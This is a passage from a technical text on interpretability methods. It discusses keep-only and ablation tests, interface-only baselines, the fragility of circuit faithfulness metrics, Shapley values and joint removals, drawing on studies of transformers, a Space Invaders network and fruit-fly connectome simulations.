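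The results varied little between random choices. If any random fifth of the layer performs nearly as well as the whole, the layer can be divided into five non-overlapping sets that each do so. A researcher who picked one of these sets for its interesting responses and found it sufficient might easily believe they had located the ability. Comparing it with random sets of the same size would correct that mistake.

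The number of neurons that suffices depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the layer they could discard at random and still keep 90 per cent of the full layer's performance. In one network, they could discard 90 per cent of the neurons for CIFAR-10 and for breeds of cats and dogs, 50 per cent for the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, and only 20 per cent for 102 kinds of flower.

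The experiment shows that a random fifth of the layer contains enough information for the task, but it isn't a keep-only test of the network, because the researchers trained a new probe for every subset. The network's own final layer has weights fitted to all 2,048 neurons and might do much worse with 410 of them. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the trained network could use that fifth without the rest, as did the reconstruction of image channels from their neighbours.

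Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the general problem in terms of causal inference. An experiment narrows the possible explanations to an equivalence class, a group of hypotheses that can't be distinguished using the available evidence. If two different sets both pass a keep-only test, the hypothesis that the mechanism is in the first set and the hypothesis that it is in the second belong to the same class for that test. They also write that an effect from ablating a circuit is evidence about that particular intervention and doesn't establish that the behaviour has a unique location.

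### The interface-only baseline

A keep-only test must also keep the parts that carry input in and output out, because no component could pass the test without them. Those parts might already be able to do the task by themselves, so the result means little without a baseline in which only they are kept.

*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this baseline matters in simulations built from connectomes, which are maps of an animal's neurons and their connections. One simulation is a published model of 4,604 neurons from a fruit fly's nerve cord. Stimulating a single neuron makes the model's motor neurons oscillate in a walking rhythm. The interface consists of this neuron and the 144 motor neurons. Earlier researchers had reported that the interface and three other neurons were enough to produce the rhythm. Mahdavi and colleagues tested that set and several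 alternatives on 32 new random draws of the model's parameters.

| Neurons kept | Number | Draws with an adequate rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | 145 | 0 of 32 |
| Interface and the three published neurons | 148 | 32 of 32 |
| The same set without any one of the three | 147 | 0 of 32 |
| Interface and three random neurons | 148 | 0 of 32 |
| Random set of 221 that includes the interface and the three | 221 | 32 of 32 |
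| Random set of 221 that includes the interface but not the three | 221 | 0 of 32 |

The first row shows that the interface fails by itself, so the three extra neurons in the second row must contribute something. The random controls show that it matters which three are added.

In a second simulation, of a different piece of nerve cord with 2,488 neurons, keeping only the interface lost just 0.051 of the response on a scale from 0 to 1. Any small set that passed a test there might have passed entirely because of the interface. The study's own search did much worse than this baseline, keeping 2,212 neurons at a tolerance of 0.5 when the 72 in the interface would have been enough.

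In a third simulation, of the fly's whole central nervous system, the interface failed in every run. Adding 93 neurons chosen from 157,670 candidates produced a set that passed, but only at a tolerance of 0.5. This set lost 0.462 of the response, so "sufficient" here means keeping slightly more than half of it.

The walking model also shows why a member of a sufficient set needn't be necessary for the behaviour. Removing neuron 1167 from the published set lowers the rhythm score by an average of 0.912, but replacing it with neuron 86 reduces the drop to 0.078. At a tolerance of 0.10, the new set is also sufficient, so the rhythm doesn't require neuron 1167, even though the published set fails without it. At a tolerance of 0.05, the new set fails, and the published set is the only one of its size that Mahdavi and colleagues found to pass. Whether a neuron counts as necessary can therefore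 depend on how much loss the researcher accepts.

The preprint rightly avoids claiming that the removed neurons are unnecessary or that any circuit it found is unique. Its numbers come from simulations, so they are not direct evidence about living flies or language models, but the logic of the baseline applies to any network.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

In a language model, the interface-only baseline is v(∅), the score when the experimenter ablates every component and leaves only the token vectors and the final conversion. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives an example of how far this can move. The task is to say which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy is about 33 per cent, which is what guessing would give. With resampling from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it is zero, because the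 replacement values actively support a wrong answer. A proposed circuit for the task also scores zero under resampling and far better under mean ablation. (The researchers who proposed it had wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, and did not claim that it was the full circuit.)

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head circuit preserved 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit margin. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeats the measurement with changes that all seem reasonable: ablating connections between components instead of whole components, replacing activations with resampled values instead of means, and ablating at every word instead of only where the circuit's description omits a component. The circuit's score ranges from below zero to above 100 per cent, depending on the combination. The original description specifies connections at particular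 positions, and the version that fits it best has a median score well above 100 per cent. By that measure, the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

A good average can also hide poor agreement on individual prompts. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the intact margin, the denominator, is close to zero. Suppose the intact margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the average margins gives 98 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 1,000, gives about 538. Neither figure shows that the circuit's margin is too small on the first prompt and ten times too large on the second.

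An example with a known mechanism shows that these differences are more than measurement error around a true score. The paper uses a tiny compiled transformer whose algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. A circuit without this connection passes under resampling, which leaves the position information in place, but fails under zero ablation, which removes it. Both results are correct, because the two tests supply the kept circuit with different information.

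Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this transformer. They used resampling, or an approximation to it, while the list of correct connections assumed zero ablation. The paper changed two of the methods to work on connections, as the third already did, and compared the results of all three with the list of connections that are correct under resampling. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

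### One circuit, both tests

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) test the same circuits both by keeping only the circuit and by removing it. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a prediction loss of 0.15. This loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

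The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

The circuits still performed their tasks when everything else was mean-ablated. Removing the circuits and leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance. The second result is more informative because the search selected the circuits for passing the keep-only test, not for causing damage when removed. The researchers also found a sufficient set in an ordinary dense model, but it was roughly 16 times larger at the same loss.

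Passing both tests rules out much of what either test leaves open. In the ideal case, removing everything outside S costs nothing and removing S costs as much as removing the whole network, so the interaction between S and the rest is

$$L(N) - L(S) - L(N \setminus S) = L(N) - L(N) - 0 = 0$$

If S and the components outside it are each treated as one group, their losses are then genuine shares of 100 and 0 per cent. The components outside S can't do the task by themselves, so if adding components never breaks a working set, every other sufficient set must include at least one member of S. S may still contain members that the task doesn't need, or OR gates whose inputs could replace one another.

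The result supports the keep-only reading and necessity. It doesn't support restoration, which is a different experiment. The researchers could switch off parts of the attention and MLP blocks, but they always kept the token vectors, the conversion to logits, and a table that adjusts the prediction according to the previous token. The result therefore supports extraction only if these components are extracted too. The researchers replaced the parts they switched off with averages over all the training text, which help the remaining parts less than averages over the task's own prompts would.

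Gao and colleagues also tested one circuit without ablating anything. In the task of closing nested lists, the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, which suggests that a long list would dilute it. The intact model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. This is good evidence that the whole model relies on the mechanism. A keep-only score can't establish that, because the kept set might work in a way that the intact network never uses.

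They regard mean ablation as an imperfect test and say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. In this method, researchers replace a component's activation with its value on another input that should be equivalent under their explanation, and check whether the output stays the same. If the second neuron in the string-closing circuit signals only the type of quotation mark, taking its value from any other string that opens with the same mark should not change the output.

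## Removing components together

An ordinary ablation removes one component, and a keep-only test removes nearly all of them. Researchers can learn much of what they want to know about how components combine from experiments between these extremes, which remove pairs or groups.

In the three-component additive, quorum and spare systems, removing any one component lowers the score by 3 points. Removing two lowers it by 6 points in the additive system, 9 in the quorum system and 3 in the spare system. Removing one pair therefore distinguishes the three systems, which single removals cannot do. One pair is enough only because the components are interchangeable. Otherwise the researcher would have to test all three pairs.

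### Shapley values

Joint removals produce many numbers, and researchers often want just one per component. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Start with every component removed and restore them one at a time in some order. Each component changes the score when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

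$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[\,v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\,\bigr]$$

where n is the number of components and Pᵢ is the set restored before component i. Interchangeable components get equal values, and a component that never changes the score gets zero. The values always sum to v(N) − v(∅), which removal losses often fail to do.

In the three systems, the change depends only on whether a component returns first, second or third.

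| Change in score when a component returns | Additive | Quorum | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Symmetry gives the same answer without any calculation, because three equal values that sum to 9 must each be 3. The reason the systems look alike becomes clearer if we write the Shapley value in terms of interactions:

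$$\varphi_i = L(i) + \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \ge 2}} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

Each interaction is split equally among its members. In the quorum system, a component gets 3 for its own loss, 3/2 from each of its two pairs and −9/3 from the triple, for a total of 3. In the spare system, the interactions have the opposite signs, and the total is again 3. The split is fair, but nobody can recover the interactions from the totals.

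Shapley values correct one fault of removal losses. When either of two components is enough for a score of 10, each has a removal loss of 0 but a Shapley value of 5. However, each also has a Shapley value of 5 when the task needs both components. Someone planning to switch off one component therefore can't tell from the Shapley values whether the score would stay at 10 or drop to 0.

### The number of subsets

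An exact Shapley calculation needs the score of every subset of components. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. At a thousand removals per second, testing all 10,296 pairs would take about ten seconds, all 487,344 triples about eight minutes, and all the subsets about 7 × 10³² years.

Researchers therefore draw random orders, remove the heads one at a time in each order until none are left, and average the change each head causes. One order takes 144 removals and gives one measurement for every head. The estimate has no systematic error, and quadrupling the number of orders halves its random error.

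Sampling is much worse at finding particular combinations. Each order includes only one state with exactly two heads missing, and the chance that they are a given pair is 1 in 10,296. Even after 1,000 orders, there is only a 9 per cent chance that the pair has been removed from an otherwise intact network. Most of the measurements come from badly damaged networks. A given head is equally likely to be removed at any position in the order, so in 93 per cent of orders at least ten of the other 143 heads are already missing.

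Removing components in groups makes an exhaustive test possible. If each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers of heads counts as one component, there are 66 pairs and 4,096 subsets. But this hides interactions inside a group. For example, a group that contains two duplicates looks indispensable even though one of them is spare, while two groups that contain one duplicate each may both look dispensable.

The choice of groups therefore matters. Meyes and colleagues studied VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights. They removed groups of filters (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) with similar weights, up to a quarter of a layer at a time. Grouping filters this way should put likely duplicates together. Removing larger groups generally did more damage, but how much more varied greatly from layer to layer.

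### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and joint removals in a network small enough to trace by hand. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network, which had 19 neurons and 51 connections and played the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human player.

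They removed every neuron and every connection separately, with 512 trials of 16 games for each. The neurons alone have 524,288 subsets and the connections about 2 × 10¹⁵, so for the joint removals they sampled 1,000 random removal orders, which gave about 70,000 different combinations.

Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection. Yet removing neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections, including that one, did almost no damage.

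Neuron 0 turned out to be the output for doing nothing. An input neuron excites it through one connection, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the inhibition, neuron 0 overpowers the other outputs and the player freezes. Without the excitation, there is nothing to inhibit. In simplified form, with a maximum score of 10:

| Exciting connection | Inhibiting connection | Score |
|---|---|---|
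| intact | intact | 10 |
| intact | removed | 0 |
| removed | intact | 10 |
| removed | removed | 10 |

Removing the inhibition lowers performance by 10, removing the excitation lowers it by 0, and removing both lowers it by 0, so the interaction (the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops) is −10. The second removal reverses the damage from the first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect and first described it in cats with brain lesions.

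The inhibiting connection gets a Shapley value of +5 and the exciting one gets −5, averaged over the two possible orders. The full network showed the same pattern, with the inhibiting connection having the highest value of all 51 connections and the exciting one being the only connection with a large negative value.

Removals that lowered the score more also disturbed the correlations between neurons' activity more. This seemed to support the single-removal ranking independently, but the disturbance was also measured by removing one component at a time, so it too could not reveal effects that appear only when components are removed together.

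Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give biased results and that Shapley values describe the contributions more accurately. The mechanism they traced is good evidence for the interaction but weaker evidence that the Shapley ranking is the right standard. The excitatory connection has a negative Shapley value only because the calculation includes states in which the inhibition is missing. It does no harm in the intact network, as its single removal correctly showed. Neuron 0 has the highest Shapley value of any neuron, but the network plays about as well without it, so the single-removal result would be more useful to an engineer deciding whether to keep it.

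They also interpret a Shapley value of 80 as 23 per cent of the network's performance. Shapley values sum to the full network's score minus its score with everything removed, so this percentage is right only if the score with everything removed is zero. That is far from certain, since random moves earn 148 points.

### Tests with a known answer

In that experiment, nobody knew the correct ranking in advance. In a stricter test, researchers set the correct answer first and then check whether a method recovers it.

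Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, ran such a test using records of damage to 41 brain areas in 581 stroke patients. They invented a mental function that depended on one or two of these areas and calculated how well each patient would perform it, given their actual damage. They then analysed the damage and the calculated scores with four methods.

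Two methods treated each area separately. One correlated the damage with the score, and the other compared patients with and without damage in the area. The two joint methods analyzed all areas together. One measured how much worse a model predicted the scores when it had no data on an area. The other estimated Shapley values, using a model to predict scores for combinations of damage that no patient had. The table gives the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as involved or not involved.

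| Invented function | Correlation | Comparing patients | Prediction | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails if one particular area is damaged | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Fails if either of two areas is damaged | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Fails only if both areas are damaged | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Product of the two areas' intact fractions | 19 | 33 | 53 | 59 |
| Average of the two areas' intact fractions | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |

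The methods that treated areas separately rarely missed an area that mattered, but they also flagged many that didn't. These false positives probably arose because a stroke tends to damage all the areas that one blood vessel supplies, so an area that doesn't matter can appear to when its neighbour does. Interactions between areas can't be the cause, because the false positives occurred even when only one area mattered. Researchers can remove one component of an artificial network and leave its neighbours intact, which avoids the problem of shared damage. The large advantage of the joint methods is therefore weak evidence of how much better they would do in an artificial network.

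The average in the last row is additive, yet both joint methods did much worse on it than on the all-or-nothing functions, including those with strong interactions. Partial damage seems to have hurt their performance more than interactions did.

Zavaglia and colleagues trained the joint methods in two or three ways and kept the most accurate results. If they judged accuracy by the known answer, the methods had an advantage they wouldn't have with real symptoms. Noise affected the size of the estimates more than the classifications. With 50 per cent noise added to the function that fails only if both areas are damaged, the Shapley method still classified 97 per cent of areas correctly. But its mis-inference error, which adds up the contributions it assigned to uninvolved areas, rose from 12 to 53 per cent.

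Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, planted interactions in 20 artificial networks of 24 components each. Every network had three redundant pairs, in which either member was enough, and three synergistic pairs, in which both were necessary. The other twelve components were critical, replaceable or nearly idle.

He removed each component on its own, removed 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and replaced one component with another in eight trials. He then trained a model on these results to predict the damage from removing the remaining pairs, which always included at least one redundant and one synergistic pair from each network.

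He ranked the pairs by the model's predicted interaction and calculated average precision, which is 1 when all the planted pairs come first. A random ranking would score about 3/276, or 0.011. The model scored 0.541 for the redundant pairs and got the sign of the interaction right for 58 of 60. It scored 0.016 for the synergistic pairs, hardly better than chance, and got the sign right for 18 per cent.

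This was a failure to predict unmeasured interactions from a sample. Tomaszewski had already checked that the planted pairs interacted as intended, so removing each of the 276 pairs in turn would have revealed the synergistic ones. That takes little compute with 24 components but a lot with thousands.

Testing such methods only on typical pairs can be misleading, because a method that ignores every interaction can have the lowest error there and still fail on the pairs that matter. Across all the unseen pairs, adding the two single losses gave an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the trained model, because most pairs barely interacted. On the planted pairs held back as a challenge, adding the losses gave an error of 0.054, compared with 0.028 for the model. Training on joint removals doesn't explain the model's lower error on the planted pairs, since a version trained only on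 single removals had an error of 0.021.

The measure of damage, the average squared change in the output probability, may also create interactions. If removing either of two components shifts the probability by the same amount in the same direction, and the shifts add, removing both does four times the damage of removing one. The components would then appear redundant even though their effects are additive.

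### Joint removal in trained networks

Researchers don't design the interactions between components in an ordinary trained network, so they have to infer them from the losses that removal causes. Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from their digit-recognition network, which has hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and found that removing a pair did more damage than the two single removals added together.

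Redundancy would produce this result, but so could additive units, because accuracy doesn't fall until the margin reaches zero. Repeating the experiment and measuring margins would show how much of the effect is due to redundancy.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* avoids that problem by using a continuous score. Each prompt is 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The first half is unpredictable, but a model can predict the second half by copying the first. The score is the drop in prediction loss from the first half to the second. In GPT-2 small, the loss falls from 12.61 to 0.21 nats.

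Induction heads make this copying possible. When a token appears again, they attend to whatever followed it last time. The study used the models' weights to sort heads into communities that seem able to exchange information, then chose the community in each model that held most of the five strongest induction heads. It used mean ablation to remove either the induction heads in that community, the other heads in it, or the whole community. The losses in the table are percentages of the intact score, and the last column gives the median loss across five random sets of heads, each as large as the whole community.

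| Model | Heads in community | Induction heads among them | Loss without those heads | Loss without the rest | Loss without the whole | Interaction | Loss without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 5 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 5 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 4 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 108.5 | +5.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 5 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | −62.9 | 63.5 |
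| Pythia 160M | 25 | 3 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 86.2 | −24.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 4 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 | −35.5 | 2.9 |

GPT-2 medium is the clearest example of what single-group removals can miss. The loss from removing its induction heads is only 4.7 per cent in the intact model, but 18 per cent after the rest of the community is removed. In GPT-Neo and Pythia 2.8B, removing the rest of the community destroys almost all the copying. Removing the induction heads as well can then reduce it only slightly further, so the interaction must be negative and nearly as large in magnitude as the loss from removing those heads alone.

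Even the sign of an interaction can depend on how the researcher divides the set. The study also divided GPT-2 small's community into three parts: the five induction heads, one head that tells each position which token came before it, and the other 24. Removing these parts separately causes losses of 60.8, 1.9 and 13.5 per cent. These total 76.2 per cent, less than the 94.7 per cent lost when all are removed together. The study takes this shortfall as evidence of redundancy. But with the division into two parts, the separate losses total 133.7 per cent, which is more than 94.7.

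Both comparisons are correct. Removing the previous-token head and the other 24 heads separately causes losses that total 15.4 per cent, while removing them together causes a loss of 72.9 per cent, an interaction of +57.5 points. The interaction between these 25 heads and the induction heads is −39.0 points. The two interactions add up to +18.5 points, the difference between the loss from removing all of these heads together (94.7 per cent) and the sum of the separate losses (76.2 per cent).

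A plausible explanation is that the previous-token head has substitutes among the 24, and the induction heads can't work unless it or a substitute supplies the information they need. The 13.5 figure is uncertain, however, because removing one of the five random sets that matched the 24 heads in size and layers destroyed 36.1 per cent of the copying.

Joint removal can also test a ranking of components. Mixtral 8x7B is a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight alternative blocks called experts, and a router chooses among them for each token. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts from the model's performance on simple arithmetic. They then removed experts in groups and tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which the intact model solved about 65 per cent.

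Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values reduced accuracy by 14 per cent. Removing a single high-ranking expert reduced it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking was therefore still useful on a harder task than the one it came from. It wasn't accurate for every expert, since removing the five lowest reduced accuracy by about 4 per cent. These results compare the top and bottom of one ranking, so they don't show that Shapley values work better than a ranking by single removals, which would take much less computation.

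Dixit and colleagues also found that the effect of removing neurons depends on how a network was trained. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise digits, some with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The networks with and without regularisation did the task about equally well when intact. In the regularised networks, removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 changed nothing. Without regularisation, accuracy was still 50 per cent after the top 40 were removed.

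### States the network never meets

All these interactions are open to the same objection. An interaction compares the performance drop from removing B after A with the drop from removing B alone, and the first drop is measured on a network already damaged in a way that training never prepared it for. With dozens of heads missing, the later layers may receive inputs unlike any they met in training, so a large interaction may reflect how the network breaks down rather than how A and B work together in normal operation. The objection applies especially to Shapley values, because they give most of their weight to networks with many parts missing.

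Some claims are about how the network behaves when damaged, so removing components is the right way to test them. To find out whether B can stand in for A, an experimenter has to look at the network without A. Similarly, a hospital's emergency generator supplies nothing on an ordinary day, and testing it means cutting the mains. The objection is stronger against claims about the intact network. The exciting connection in the Space Invaders player would cause harm if the inhibition failed, but its negative Shapley value does not show that the intact player is worse off for having it.

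Researchers can make unnatural states less likely by choosing better replacement values. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses averages instead of zeros, but this only partly solves the problem when components are removed together. Suppose two heads always write opposite values, either +1 and −1 or −1 and +1. Their averages are both 0, a combination that no input produces. Resampling the heads independently gives them the same value half the time, which no input does either. Taking both replacements from the same other input keeps the removed heads consistent with each other, though they may still be inconsistent with the heads that remain.

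Controls can detect a general breakdown. Removing 30 random heads from GPT-2 small, with the same number in each layer as the community, reduced copying by a median of 1.9 per cent and a maximum of 4.9 per cent. Removing the community hardly changed the loss on the first, unpredictable half of the prompts, but raised the loss on the copied half from 0.21 to 11.76 nats. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.7. The removal clearly harmed the model's general performance, but it harmed copying far more than anything else these tests measured.

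GPT-2 large fails the same checks. Removing its community of 184 heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 120, and raised the loss on the unpredictable half of the prompts by 2.2 nats. The removal damaged the model so broadly that its interaction of +5.5 is little evidence of how the heads work together. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets of heads also destroyed most of the copying, and the study rightly does not count that model as evidence.

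A network that passes these controls may still be in an unfamiliar state. Removing random heads may disturb the residual stream less than removing the chosen ones, so it shows only that the network can still work without that many heads. A closer control would match the sets by how much their removal changes the stream, as Gong and colleagues did when they matched random sets to the name movers.

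A more direct answer is to weaken the components slightly instead of removing them. Let a and b be the strengths of two components, either of which suffices at full strength, and let the score be 10(a + b − ab). Removing both gives an interaction of 10. Weakening only one to 90 per cent leaves the score at 10, and weakening both lowers it to 9.9, so the interaction is 0.1. This is a hundred times smaller, but a breakdown is a much less likely explanation for it because the network is still close to its normal state. Gong and colleagues' partial removals also suggest that the interaction doesn't depend on full removal, since the backups in GPT-2 small already mattered more when the name movers were at three quarters of their strength.

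An interaction that appears when components are slightly weakened is probably present in the intact network's normal range. But slight weakening can miss a real interaction, because a backup that responds only past some threshold would have no effect until the damage was severe.
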